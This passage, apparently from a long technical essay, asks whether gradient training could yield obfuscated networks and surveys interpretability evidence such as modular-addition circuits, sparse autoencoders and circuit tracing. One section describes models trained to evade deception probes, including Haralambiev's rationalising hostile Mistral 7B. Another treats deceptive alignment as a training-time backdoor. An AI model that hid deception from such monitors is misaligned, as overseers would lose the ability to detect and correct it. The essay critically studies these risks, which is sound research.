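Cryptographic programs are hard for gradient descent to find because it has to improve a network in small steps. Changing one gate in one usually makes the output useless, and a half-built cipher is no more useful than a random circuit. If a mechanism only helps once it is complete, gradient descent gets no signal for building the first part.

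Parity is the standard example. The answer is 1 if an odd number of bits in a secret subset S of the n input bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. *The subset parity learning problem*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, explains why gradient methods can't learn a randomly chosen parity in any feasible number of steps, even though linear algebra recovers S from about 2n examples. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so if S has 40 bits, a network that has found 39 of them still gets only half its answers right.

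A short calculation shows how weak the signal is. Write the parity as χ_S(x), with values +1 and −1, and let f(x) be the network's output. If the loss is half the average squared error, its gradient for a weight w is

∂L/∂w = E[f(x) · ∂f(x)/∂w] − E[χ_S(x) · ∂f(x)/∂w].

Only the second term depends on S. The 2ⁿ possible parities are orthogonal functions, so the squares of this term, summed over every possible S, equal exactly E[(∂f/∂w)²]. For a typical S, the term is therefore about 2^(n/2) times smaller than ∂f/∂w. When n is 100, that is a factor of about 10¹⁵, and it would take around 10³⁰ examples to distinguish the term from sampling noise. The calculation does not depend on the network's architecture.

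The calculation assumes that S is random, so it doesn't cover a particular parity such as that of all n bits, which involves no secret. In practice, gradient methods don't learn that parity any more easily. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) gives a hardness result for fixed parities. Pseudorandom functions are even harder to learn, because if they are secure, no efficient method can learn them from examples. Training is very unlikely to learn one from its data by accident.

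One objection is that gradient descent can make progress without visibly lowering the loss. It does learn parities of a few bits, in a number of steps that grows roughly as n to a power proportional to the number of bits in S. The loss may stay flat for most of those steps while the weights move steadily towards a solution, so a flat loss curve doesn't prove that gradient descent has no path to one.

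A bigger objection is that the training data can supply the missing steps. The impossibility result covers a learner that sees only the final answer. If the examples also included the running parity after each bit, each step would combine only two bits, which is easy to learn. *The subset parity learning problem* makes the same point about richer examples and loss functions, and adds that a language model that has read enough mathematics might solve a parity problem by reasoning about it. Human writing is full of worked intermediate steps. Theorists have also shown that, with a contrived architecture and starting weights, stochastic gradient descent can imitate any efficient learning algorithm. So whether an incremental path exists depends on the data and where training starts, as well as on the function.

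These results also don't establish obfuscation, because they concern which functions training can find, while obfuscation concerns which implementation of a function it finds. A parity function is hard to learn but easy to read, because someone who sets a network's weights by hand to compute it can point to the bits in S. An obfuscated calculator, by contrast, computes something easy in an unreadable way.

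The essay proposes that a network can learn only mechanisms built from simpler pieces, each of which training could find without extraordinary luck and lowered the loss when it appeared. If so, every learned mechanism had useful parts at some stage, which makes a fully obfuscated mechanism unlikely. Later training could still blend those parts until they are hard to separate.

### Values that later layers have to use

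Training shapes the activations in a given layer, say layer 10, only through their effect on the output, and that effect passes through the later layers. Each of those layers is simple, and gradient descent fitted all of them. If they could learn to use a value in layer 10, another network trained on the same activations should be able to learn to use it too. On this view, gradient descent can't easily obfuscate a value enough to prevent a similar learner from using it.

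Each gate in an obfuscated circuit can use the values it receives from earlier gates, so the fact that a network's later layers can use the outputs of earlier ones doesn't rule out obfuscation. But a compiler writes an encoding and the gates that read it together, whereas a trained network's later layers had to learn the encoding from data with a practical amount of training. The argument against obfuscation is therefore only as strong as the claim that training proceeds by small, useful steps.

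It also has a limited reach. A value that isn't used until twenty layers later may go through a lot of processing first, so a simple decoder might not be able to read it in layer 10. Earlier and later layers also change together during training, so they can develop an arbitrary code that works for both but that a new decoder would have to learn from scratch.

Even if a second network learns to use the first network's activations, it may not help a person much, because it decodes them without explaining them. To train a decoder to detect French text, someone has to think of looking for French and supply labelled examples. If the network represents a property that nobody has a name for, there are no labels to train on. A decoder can also learn a shortcut, such as predicting what the labeller would say, which may be simpler than reading the network's own representation.

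A distinction that matters to us may be absent from the network. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) treats this as a more basic question than whether explanations can be found with little computation, and suggests tests for prime numbers as a trial case. One quick test checks whether aⁿ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n. Every prime n passes for any a that isn't a multiple of n, but 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, also passes for every a that shares no factor with it. A network that relied on this test could use the result in all its later layers without computing anything that separates 13 from 561. ARC wanted to know whether an algorithm could mechanically turn such a test into one that distinguishes primes from composites like 561. If such conversions are infeasible in general, then in a sense the model doesn't have the information an interpreter is looking for, and calling it hidden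 would be misleading.

### A bias towards simple functions

Networks may lean towards simple functions before training has even begun. The covariance calculation in Dunbar and Aaronson shows how this happens in wide networks with random weights. Let k measure how similar the network's internal values are for two different inputs, with 0 for unrelated and 1 for identical. Each layer maps k to a new value C(k), which depends only on the neurons' nonlinear function. For the ReLU, it works out as

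C(k) = [√(1 − k²) + k(π − arccos k)] / π.

For two unrelated inputs, k starts at 0, rises to 0.32 after one application, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three, and continues towards 1. This is why deep random ReLU networks give similar outputs for different inputs. A pseudorandom function gives unrelated outputs even for inputs that differ in a single bit, so by this measure ReLU networks start training far from anything cryptographic.

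Tanh has the opposite effect. Dunbar and Aaronson connect this to earlier findings that random tanh networks favour complex functions, whereas random ReLU networks favour simple ones. The GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU that many language models have used, behaves like the ReLU. But the theory covers only plain stacks of layers, without the attention and residual connections of a transformer.

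The starting point may also matter little by the end of training, because predicting text well requires a complicated function and training moves the network towards one. Parity is a counterexample to the hope that training will still always find the simplest function that fits. The rule "add up these forty bits and check whether the total is odd" is very short, yet gradient descent doesn't find it. *The subset parity learning problem* concludes that language models probably solve complex problems with general methods that they could reach in stages, which may not be the most efficient methods. A bias towards methods that are easy to reach could leave a network with a messier mechanism than the task requires.

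A simple function can also have an unreadable implementation, as Read's formula showed on a small scale, and it isn't necessarily benign. A commenter on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Matolcsi's critique of ARC's programme, accepts that deep learning roughly combines a preference for simplicity with evidence from data, but points out that this preference doesn't necessarily rule out a model that behaves well only to get an opportunity to misbehave later.

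### Rewards for secrecy and clarity

The usual training loss depends only on the network's outputs, so obfuscating the weights wouldn't in itself lower it. Obfuscation would probably raise the loss, because weights used to scramble a computation aren't available for predicting the next word. Known forms of obfuscation add enormous overhead, and training pushes a network to use its weights efficiently, which leaves few to spare.

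Gradient training does not reward clarity, and using weights efficiently often makes them harder to understand, even if no one intends to hide anything. The main example is superposition, in which the same weights take part in many unrelated computations.

But superposition has a limit that cryptographic scrambling lacks. Interference between features makes predictions worse, so training discourages too much overlap between features that are often active together. This favours weights whose features are entangled but recoverable, because researchers can look for the structure that lets the network keep those features apart, although the search could still be impractical.

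### Training that rewards concealment

These arguments change if training penalises a model for what a detector finds in its activations, such as signs of deception. Training can then lower the penalty by making the model stop deceiving or by making it deceive in ways the detector misses. Gupta and Jenner showed in 2025 that models can learn to evade such detectors when training explicitly rewards them for it.

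Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, makes the bolder proposal that ordinary safety training could have this effect with no detector in the loop. Safety training rewards models for answers that seem coherent and well justified. According to the paper, this pushes models away from bad behaviour that conflicts with their other internal representations and towards bad behaviour backed by a consistent rationale, which is harder to detect. As the rationales become more elaborate, the rule that determines when a model misbehaves could become as hard to predict as a pseudorandom function, and safety training would then act as an unintended obfuscator.

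To test part of this, Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B, an open language model with about seven billion weights, to give hostile answers to questions about losing weight and normal answers to everything else. One version gave the hostile answer directly. The other first wrote a short rationale that presented hostility as a way to protect the user, and its training penalised any mismatch between the rationale and the answer. The direct version gave hostile answers to 97.4% of the target questions and 5.4% of ordinary ones, while the rationalising version gave them to 94.9% of the target questions and no ordinary ones.

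Haralambiev then applied linear probes, which measure how far the activations point along a direction that separates honest from deceptive answers in a handful of examples. One probe read the activations at the end of the question, before the model had written anything:

| Layers | Direct version flagged | Rationalising version flagged | Original model flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
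| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

The paper emphasises the middle row, where the rationalising version looks no more deceptive than the original model. But the probe flagged the original model, which had no hostile training, a third of the time in those layers and 83% of the time in earlier ones. A probe with that many false alarms provides little evidence when it misses something. The rates for individual layers are all multiples of 25%, which suggests each is based on about four test questions.

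Another probe read the activations just after the model's own rationale. It always flagged the direct version and never flagged the rationalising version, and results were consistent in Gemma 3 4B, a smaller model from a different family. The probe's scale set the average for deceptive examples at 0 and the average for honest ones at 1. The rationalising version scored about 10, far above the original model's score of about 0.55, so a probe that also flagged unusually high scores would have caught it in most of the layers tested. When Haralambiev replaced the model's rationale with a hand-written one with the same meaning, the probe flagged the model 100% of the time, so the evasion depended on the model's exact words. This is a good reason not to trust a single probe, but it isn't evidence of hidden computation in the weights.

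The paper also proves that if a pseudorandom function decides when a model misbehaves, no efficient algorithm that can only query the model can predict which new inputs will trigger the misbehaviour. The model in the theorem misbehaves on about half of all inputs, so anyone who ran it a few times would notice the misbehaviour, even though they couldn't predict when it would happen.

The theorem establishes less about someone who can read the activations. A model that switches between two behaviours must compute which one to use, and the result could be plainly visible in a single neuron. Haralambiev acknowledges in an appendix that the proof treats the network as a black box, and that extending it to someone with the weights would require iO. Haralambiev leaves that extension as a conjecture and partly justifies the black-box assumption with the idea that safety training obfuscates, which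 is the claim the paper was meant to support. The experiment's trigger was also nothing like a pseudorandom function, since anyone can recognise a question about losing weight.

Haralambiev calls the task a toy and says that the real complexity of rationalised triggers is an open question. The training also deliberately rewarded hostility, which ordinary safety training doesn't do. Safety training may still push models towards obfuscation, but this experiment gives that hypothesis little support.

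### When altered behaviour can be detected

Christiano and colleagues studied whether someone with a function's full description can tell when it is misbehaving, which is a narrower question than whether weights are readable. They model it as a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from some class. A trigger input x* is then picked at random. Next, the attacker chooses an altered function f* from the same class that must differ from f on x* but on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, with equal probability, and has to decide which.

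If the defender has unlimited computing power, the answer depends on the class's VC dimension, d. This is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. For neural networks it is similar to the number of weights. Theorem 4.1 shows that the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". The defender can be almost certain to win if ε is much smaller than 1/d, and otherwise can't be.

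The defender's winning strategy is to train replacements for the suspect function. The defender labels random inputs using the suspect function and trains a new function on them. The sample is small enough that it probably contains no input on which f and f* differ, so the new function should resemble f. The defender repeats this several times with fresh samples, takes a majority vote of the new functions on the input in question, and raises an alarm if the vote disagrees with the suspect function.

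This can take exponential time because the general learning method behind it is slow. Corollary 5.2 covers classes that are efficiently PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable, meaning a fast algorithm can learn any function in the class to any chosen accuracy from random examples, whatever the input distribution. The corollary states that every such class is also efficiently defendable as long as ε is below a certain polynomially small bound, so altered behaviour can be detected at run time.

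Theorem 5.5 gives the opposite result for polynomial-size Boolean circuits. If iO and one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse) exist, no efficient defender can do more than negligibly better than guessing. This is true even when f and f* differ on only one input, where a defender with unlimited time would win easily.

There is a large gap between these results. Christiano and colleagues don't know whether an efficient defence exists for circuits of logarithmic depth, whose longest chain of gates grows only with the logarithm of the input length. These circuits may be closer to real networks than general circuits are, because a transformer with a fixed number of layers does a fairly shallow computation each time it produces a token. But the whole computation becomes deeper when the transformer writes out intermediate steps and reads them back.

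In at least one case, a defender does better by examining the mechanism than by learning. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input bits and ends at a leaf that gives the answer. If the inputs are uniformly random, a leaf thirty questions deep receives about one input in a billion. To change the tree's answers on very few inputs, an attacker has to involve a deep leaf in either the original tree or the altered one, and random inputs rarely reach deep leaves in a tree of moderate size. The defender can therefore run the tree once and raise an alarm if the path is unusually long. Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence and say that they have few other examples.

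### From the theorems to trained networks

Corollary 5.2 doesn't automatically apply to trained networks, even though learning produced them, because it requires a single fast algorithm that can learn every function in the class. The class of all networks of a given size doesn't qualify, since these networks can implement essentially any circuit of similar size, including the ones that Theorem 5.5 covers. Training produces only some of these networks, and nobody has shown whether those form a class that does qualify.

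The random trigger is another problem. Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* is motivated by the possibility that a model cooperates while it detects signs of being in training and stops when those signs are missing. It treats this behaviour, called deceptive alignment, as a kind of backdoor in which the training process acts as the attacker. The analogy favours the defender in some respects. If a deceptive model differed from a cooperative one on more than about 1/d of inputs, the difference would probably show up during training, and training would remove it. This suggests that ε is small enough for detection to be possible in principle.

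But training replacements works because a random trigger is unlikely to appear in a small sample. A deceptive model's trigger would instead depend on its reasoning about whether it was in training, and the replacements might acquire the same tendency in the same way. Christiano and colleagues say that this defence may only be exploiting a flaw in their analogy. The defence also uses the suspect function only to label examples, without examining how it works, so a perfect detector of this kind could exist even if the weights were completely unreadable.

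Theorem 5.5 guarantees that some circuits defeat every efficient defender, but it doesn't show that gradient descent ever reaches one. Ordinary training has no attacker designing the network, so any misbehaviour would have to come from the architecture and the data.

This is why Christiano and colleagues consider informal obfuscation much more plausible in a trained network than their own construction. The Alignment Research Center supports this view by noting that most trained networks are still largely obfuscated to the people who study them. These networks have been hard to understand, but weights that were only entangled would have been just as hard to understand until researchers had the right method.

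## Circuits and features found so far

Researchers have worked out, fully or in part, how some trained networks compute their answers. The most thorough accounts are of tiny networks trained on arithmetic. Accounts of language models are much less complete, but they cover more interesting behaviour.

### A network that adds by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. The two inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 112, and the answer is their sum, minus 113 if the sum is 113 or more. The network has four attention heads, 512 neurons and a residual stream of 128 numbers. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. The architecture does not encode that 5 comes after 4, because each number is a token with its own vector.

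The structure of those vectors shows up after a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of values as a sum of waves. Across the 113 inputs, only six of the 56 possible frequencies have any appreciable size, and later parts of the network use five of them: k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For each of these frequencies, the network represents the number a as

cos(2πka/113) and sin(2πka/113).

These are the coordinates of a point on a circle, and the point moves k/113 of the way round each time a goes up by one. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding two angles. The network combines the waves for a and b into cos(2πk(a+b)/113) and the matching sine, and its last matrices give every candidate answer c the score

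score(c) = Σ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

where the sum runs over the five frequencies and each αₖ is a positive constant. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

A single frequency would separate the answers poorly because, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains, the answers next to the right one on the circle would score almost as high. With one wave, the best wrong answer gets more than 99.8% of the right answer's score. With all five waves weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6, because a wrong answer that scores well at one frequency scores badly at another.

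Nanda and colleagues tested this account by replacing or removing parts of the network. The original loss was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷.

| Change to the network | Loss afterwards |
|---|---|
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas in sines and cosines | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the output scores with the best-fitting sum of five cosines | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten predicted directions in the neuron activations | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
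| Remove those ten directions and keep everything else | 5.27 |

Without the ten directions, the network does worse than random guessing, which gives a loss of about 4.7. Keeping only what the explanation describes improves the network, which suggests that the rest is mostly noise. Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the output also raises the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency does not.

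### How the circuit formed

The network first memorised its training pairs and failed on new ones. Thousands of passes through the data later, it suddenly learned to answer the new ones too, a pattern called grokking. The network's answers alone suggest that a mechanism appeared all at once, which would count against the argument that gradient descent builds mechanisms in small useful steps.

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they could measure how much each earlier version of the network relied on them. The circuit grew steadily between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while the training and test losses stayed flat. The test loss fell only afterwards, as the network lost its memorised answers.

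Weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight slightly at each update, seems to have largely driven those steps. The wave circuit solves the task with smaller weights than the memorised table. Without weight decay or some other form of regularisation, the networks didn't grok at all. So a training rule unrelated to readability favoured the more readable of two solutions. It may not do so on harder tasks, where the solution with the smallest weights could be very hard to read.

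### What later work corrected

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Nanda and colleagues showed what the MLP layer produces without explaining how. Adding angles requires products such as cos(wa)·cos(wb), where w = 2πk/113, and a ReLU neuron can't multiply its inputs.

The answer starts from what each neuron receives. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, build on the finding that the input to a first-layer neuron is close to a plain sum of two waves, cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ), with a shift φ that differs from neuron to neuron. By a standard identity, this equals

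2 cos(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ).

The ReLU cuts off the negative half of this wave, and cutting a wave in this way creates a component at twice the frequency, cos(w(a + b) + 2φ). Now add up many neurons whose shifts are spread evenly round the circle, giving each a weight of cos(2φ). Everything else cancels, which leaves a multiple of

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b)).

The second factor is the wave the network needs. The first weakens the signal as a side effect when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle. Different pairs have a weak signal at different frequencies, which is another reason to use several frequencies.

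A second correction concerns whether separately trained networks learn the same algorithm. In 2023 Zhong and colleagues reported that small changes to the attention mechanism led networks to learn one of two different algorithms, the Clock and the Pizza. This would have been discouraging if true, because it would have meant that even a trivial task had unrelated solutions. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared hundreds of trained networks, along with models that Zhong's team had published, and found the same flat disc of first-layer values in both types. They conclude that the Clock form is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally. A network that receives its two inputs side by side, instead of added together, learns a four-dimensional shape, and the disc is a simple projection of it.

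Nanda and colleagues were right about the waves and the final scores but used the wrong formula for the neurons' first step, even though their ablations had succeeded. An ablation can show that a direction matters without confirming every detail of how the network computes it.

Networks trained on multiplication modulo a prime also have this structure, but it becomes visible when the inputs are reordered. Earlier researchers had found that these networks use every frequency, with no sparse pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) traces this to the choice of coordinates. Modulo 7, for example, every nonzero number is a power of 3: 2 is 3², 4 is 3⁴ and 1 is 3⁶. Multiplying 2 by 4 means adding the exponents 2 and 4 to get 6, which gives the answer 1. Listing the inputs by exponent instead of in their usual order turns multiplication into addition, and the sparse waves reappear. The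 weights were entangled but recoverable, and an analyst using the wrong order would have taken them for unstructured.

### The addition network and the tests for obfuscation

The addition network does well on all five tests. Partial explanations recover most of its behaviour, as replacing 433 neurons showed. Its intermediate values are readable, with the predicted wave explaining 93% to 98% of the variance in each of the ten directions. Edits have the predicted effects, and separate training runs share the same geometry. The network tolerates losing about 95% of its frequencies, though damage to the five that matter is serious.

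Nanda and colleagues report that finding the explanation took a lot of manual effort and that their measures are specific to small networks on one task. It helped that mathematicians have understood waves and modular arithmetic for two centuries. Someone studying a network that had learned an unfamiliar algorithm would not know which transform to try.

### From attention heads to dictionaries

The early circuits found in language models consisted of attention heads. In 2021 and 2022, researchers at Anthropic described induction heads, which complete repeated sequences. For example, after "Mr Dursley" appears in a text, a head in an early layer marks "Dursley" as the word that followed "Mr". When "Mr" appears again, a head in a later layer finds that mark and copies "Dursley". In 2022 Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small, a model with about 120 million weights, completes sentences such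 as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They identified 26 heads that together detect the repeated name, suppress it and copy the other one. Intervention tests supported both accounts, but each covers one narrow behaviour and explains little about the MLP layers.

Researchers have widened the search with sparse autoencoders, training a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4 and one of 34 million on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Only about 12 million of the Claude latents are ever active. Many latents probably overlap, so, as Shi and colleagues stress, the dictionary sizes are not counts of features. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) list examples in *Position*, including a latent for the Byzantine Empire, which responds to English, French and Spanish text, and one for the dangers of mixing bleach and ammonia.

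SAEs have done poorly in some practical comparisons. In one set of 113 classification tasks, classifiers using SAE latents did no better than those using raw activations. Prompting or fine-tuning a model also changed its behaviour more effectively than adjusting latents. Peng and colleagues argue that these tasks all start from a concept someone has already named, whereas SAEs are better suited to suggesting concepts nobody thought to look for. This distinction matters here because an analyst facing an unfamiliar network doesn't know in advance what to look for.

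Some latents also control behaviour. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries on the Qwen3 models and found latents that make a model more likely to refuse requests. But they chose the latents by how active they were on the text of a refusal, and they counted any answer containing a phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a refusal. A latent that only makes apologies more likely could therefore pass this test without being part of the mechanism that produces refusals.

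Marks and colleagues looked for circuits of latents by inserting SAEs into Pythia-70M, a small research model, and estimating how much each latent contributed to subject-verb agreement. About 100 latents accounted for most of the behaviour, while it took around 1,500 neurons to account for half. However, the circuits they interpreted were smaller and recovered only 21% of the behaviour. Their calculation also included the SAEs' reconstruction errors as unexplained parts, and removing some of these severely disrupted the model.

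### Circuit tracing

SAEs describe the activations at one place in a network but not how one layer's latents produce the next layer's, because an MLP's nonlinearity lies in between. A transcoder gets round this by imitating the MLP itself. It takes the MLP's input, turns on a few latents, and uses them to predict the MLP's output. If latent i in an early layer and latent j in a later one are both active, the direct effect of i on j's input is

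(activity of i) × (output direction of i · input direction of j).

The second factor is the same for every text, so researchers can read off from the transcoders how the two latents connect.

Two Anthropic reports in 2025 built on this idea. Ameisen and colleagues introduced the cross-layer transcoder, whose latents read from one layer and help predict the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. A feature that persists through many layers then needs only one latent. In one example, a chain of seven latents in successive layers became a single latent in the first of those layers.

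The method then draws an attribution graph for a given prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active latents and the possible next words, and its edges show how much each node contributes to the next. To keep this manageable, the method takes the attention patterns from the original model as fixed, so the graph doesn't explain why a head attended where it did. It also adds an error node at every layer and position to make up the difference between the transcoder's prediction and the real MLP output. With these corrections, the graph reproduces the model's answer exactly, even if the transcoders are inaccurate.

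The replacement score is therefore a better measure of how much the graph explains than exact agreement with the model, which is uninformative on this point. The score is the share of influence from the input to the output that travels through latents without passing through an error node. Cross-layer transcoders scored 0.61, against 0.37 for transcoders trained separately on each layer. Even with cross-layer transcoders, 39% of the influence passes through at least one node that nobody has interpreted, in addition to everything hidden in the fixed attention patterns.

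In the companion report, Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. In one of their best-known examples, the model was writing a rhyming couplet. A latent for the word "rabbit" was active before the model started the second line, and the model ended the line with that word. When the researchers suppressed the latent, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". An obfuscated program shouldn't let researchers read an intermediate value, edit it, and get an outcome that follows from their proposed mechanism, as they did here. But the researchers say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter.

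The form of the transcoder can also affect the explanation. In the addition example, Lindsey and colleagues found a separate latent for each sum, like the entries in a lookup table. They have since proposed replacing such latents with a smaller number of linear maps, each handling a range of cases. If that works, the table was partly an artifact of the transcoder, which can only represent a computation as a list of separate latents.

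*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) gives a far more compact account of addition in another model, Llama-3.1-8B, which is open and has eight billion weights. It describes work by Feucht and colleagues, who found that the model uses one base-10 addition mechanism for ordinary sums and for questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model reuses this mechanism instead of having a twelve-position circle for months and a seven-position one for weekdays. Reuse makes a model easier to explain, because one finding covers several behaviours. It's also hard to reconcile with the idea that training scrambles each behaviour separately.

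### Whole networks as short programs

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) tried to explain entire networks instead of single behaviours. They first rewrite a trained transformer, without changing what it computes, in RASP, a programming language whose basic operations mirror those of a transformer. This program is as complicated as the original network, so they use interventions to find a small part of it that is enough to reproduce the behaviour. Bakalova (2026) reports in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* that this method produces readable programs for small models trained on simple algorithms and artificial languages.

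The method automates some of what Nanda and colleagues did by hand, which suggests that the work needed to find an explanation can fall quickly. However, Bakalova's results are for transformers that still work on inputs longer than any in their training data. Theorists already expected such networks to contain short programs, since a rule that extends to longer inputs is usually simple. The results are much weaker evidence about networks that succeed without a general rule.

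### The smallest networks

If trained networks were readable in general, we would expect to be able to explain very small ones completely. To test this, ARC released a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights each in January 2026. *AlgZoo* reports that ARC's researchers more or less fully understand one with 32 weights but not one with 432.

Several of the networks read a sequence of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second-largest. The smallest reads only two numbers, has ten weights, and is wrong about once in 13,000 tries. Its output is piecewise linear, and ARC's researchers checked each piece. In most cases the larger coefficient is on the correct side, and in the rest the two coefficients agree to within one part in 2,048, which predicts the observed error rate almost exactly. Their surprise accounting comes to about 40 bits, plausibly no more than the amount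 of selection that training applied to the weights. ARC counts this as a full understanding.

The network with 432 weights has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. Part of it is easy to follow. After some rescaling, two of its neurons, p and q, update as each new number x arrives by approximately

p ← ReLU(p + q)

q ← ReLU(x − p − q),

where both right-hand sides use the old values. Suppose p + q holds the largest number so far, or zero if none has been positive. Then p takes on that value, and q becomes the amount by which x exceeds it, if any. Their new sum is the updated maximum. Three more neurons build on this pair to track the largest number with one recent entry left out, a useful ingredient for finding the second-largest.

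The other eleven neurons are more densely connected, and ARC's researchers couldn't say what most of them do. They used the same idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time, but it has 22 neurons, and they couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to it. They also couldn't calculate the trained network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as by running it on random inputs. ARC would consider an equally efficient calculation a major research breakthrough.

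Readers of the post made some progress. One comment, *Okay, you successfully nerd-sniped me into interpreting the model :)*, fits the activity of four neurons to a simple formula involving the largest number, the second-largest and the time since the largest appeared. The formula explains 99.2% of the variance, but the commenter had only a partial idea of how the weights produce it and hadn't looked at ten of the other neurons. Another commenter found that the network stores positions as a kind of spiral, and that removing almost any neuron badly damages its accuracy. When asked whether the analysis could yield an estimate of the accuracy, this commenter offered further calculations but didn't settle the question. In *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, an August talk about these networks, Hilton (2026) still described them as remarkably hard to interpret fully.

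The network's running maximum is perfectly legible, its other neurons follow smooth patterns, and the readers' partial accounts kept improving, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the network is obfuscated. ARC's standard is also much stricter than the one Nanda and colleagues used. It requires a numerical prediction that accounts for every small approximation, and a description can be correct and useful without meeting it.

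*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) shows that tracking statistics from layer to layer is now more efficient than sampling on wide random networks. But training adds structure that these statistics miss. In this case, several people could not fully work out the structure in just 432 weights, so larger trained networks may be harder still to understand.

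### Whether the method supplies the structure

Much of the evidence from language models depends on dictionaries that researchers train themselves, such as sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE might find tidy, nameable latents in almost anything, in which case finding them would be weak evidence about the network. Several teams have tested this by looking for "features" where there should be none.

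Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies whose weights they replaced with random numbers of similar size. A language model wrote a description of each latent, then tried to predict from the description which words would activate it. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the descriptions worked about as well for the random copies as for the trained models.

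The reason is probably that a random network still treats the same word consistently. The vector for "Tuesday" comes out of each random layer scrambled but recognisable, so an SAE can learn a latent that responds to it. When Heap and colleagues gave each word a new random vector every time it occurred, the scores dropped to near chance. They also found a difference that the scores do not measure. Latents in later layers of the trained models respond to a wider variety of words, as we would expect of more abstract features, while those in the random copies still respond to only one word or a few.

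High interpretability scores are therefore weak evidence about what a network has learned. But this doesn't suggest that trained networks are obfuscated. Obfuscation should make a program's intermediate values unreadable, yet in these networks one can recover the input from the intermediate values even when the weights are random.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network and randomised part of the dictionary instead. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, while limiting how far the latents' output directions could move from their random starting points. These restricted dictionaries scored nearly as well as ordinary SAEs: 0.87 against 0.90 on automated interpretability, and 0.69 against 0.72 when a classifier had to detect a concept from a single latent.

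These scores can be explained by the encoder, which determines when a latent is active and was still free to learn while the latents' output directions were fixed. Automated interpretability and single-latent detection depend only on when a latent is active. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder instead, only about 30% of latents had an interpretability score above 0.7.

A third comparison appears more damaging, because it involves intervening on the model. The researchers edit latents to make the model place Paris in Japan, for instance, while it still believes that Parisians speak French. Restricted dictionaries scored 0.73 and ordinary ones 0.72. But this figure comes from dictionaries whose directions could move part of the way, whereas the 0.69 for concept detection comes from completely frozen ones. The results for one type of SAE at layer 12 show how much this matters:

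| How close each direction had to stay to its random start (cosine) | Variance explained | Concept detection | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| At least 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| At least 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| At least 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Completely frozen | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

A dictionary direction held to a cosine of 0.80 with its random starting direction can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a learned direction. Two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Nearly frozen dictionaries could therefore learn a great deal, so their success is weak evidence that random directions are good enough.

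The completely frozen dictionaries do worse than their score of 0.56 suggests. The editing score gives equal weight to whether the chosen fact changed and whether the other facts stayed the same, so an edit that does nothing scores about 0.5. Ordinary SAEs score 0.22 above that baseline, and the frozen ones 0.06 above it. Learned directions therefore give more causal control than random ones, at least at this layer. At layer 19, every dictionary scored between 0.49 and 0.51, which suggests that none of them could edit the facts there.

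A count of causal effects is poor evidence of understanding, because almost any sizeable change to a network's activations will affect its output. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) counts the latents whose estimated effect on the output exceeds a fixed threshold. Replacing the trained output directions with random ones reduced the count only from 328 to 225.

SAEs can also miss structure that is there, and how much they find can depend on the type of SAE. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known feature directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. When all the features were equally common, three of four standard types of SAE recovered almost none of the directions, although they explained about 67% of the variance. The fourth, which allows a fixed number of active latents on each input, recovered 99.9%.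 With more realistic data, in which some features were much rarer than others, the fourth type recovered only 43%, and the others recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common features.

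## Splitting the weights into simple parts

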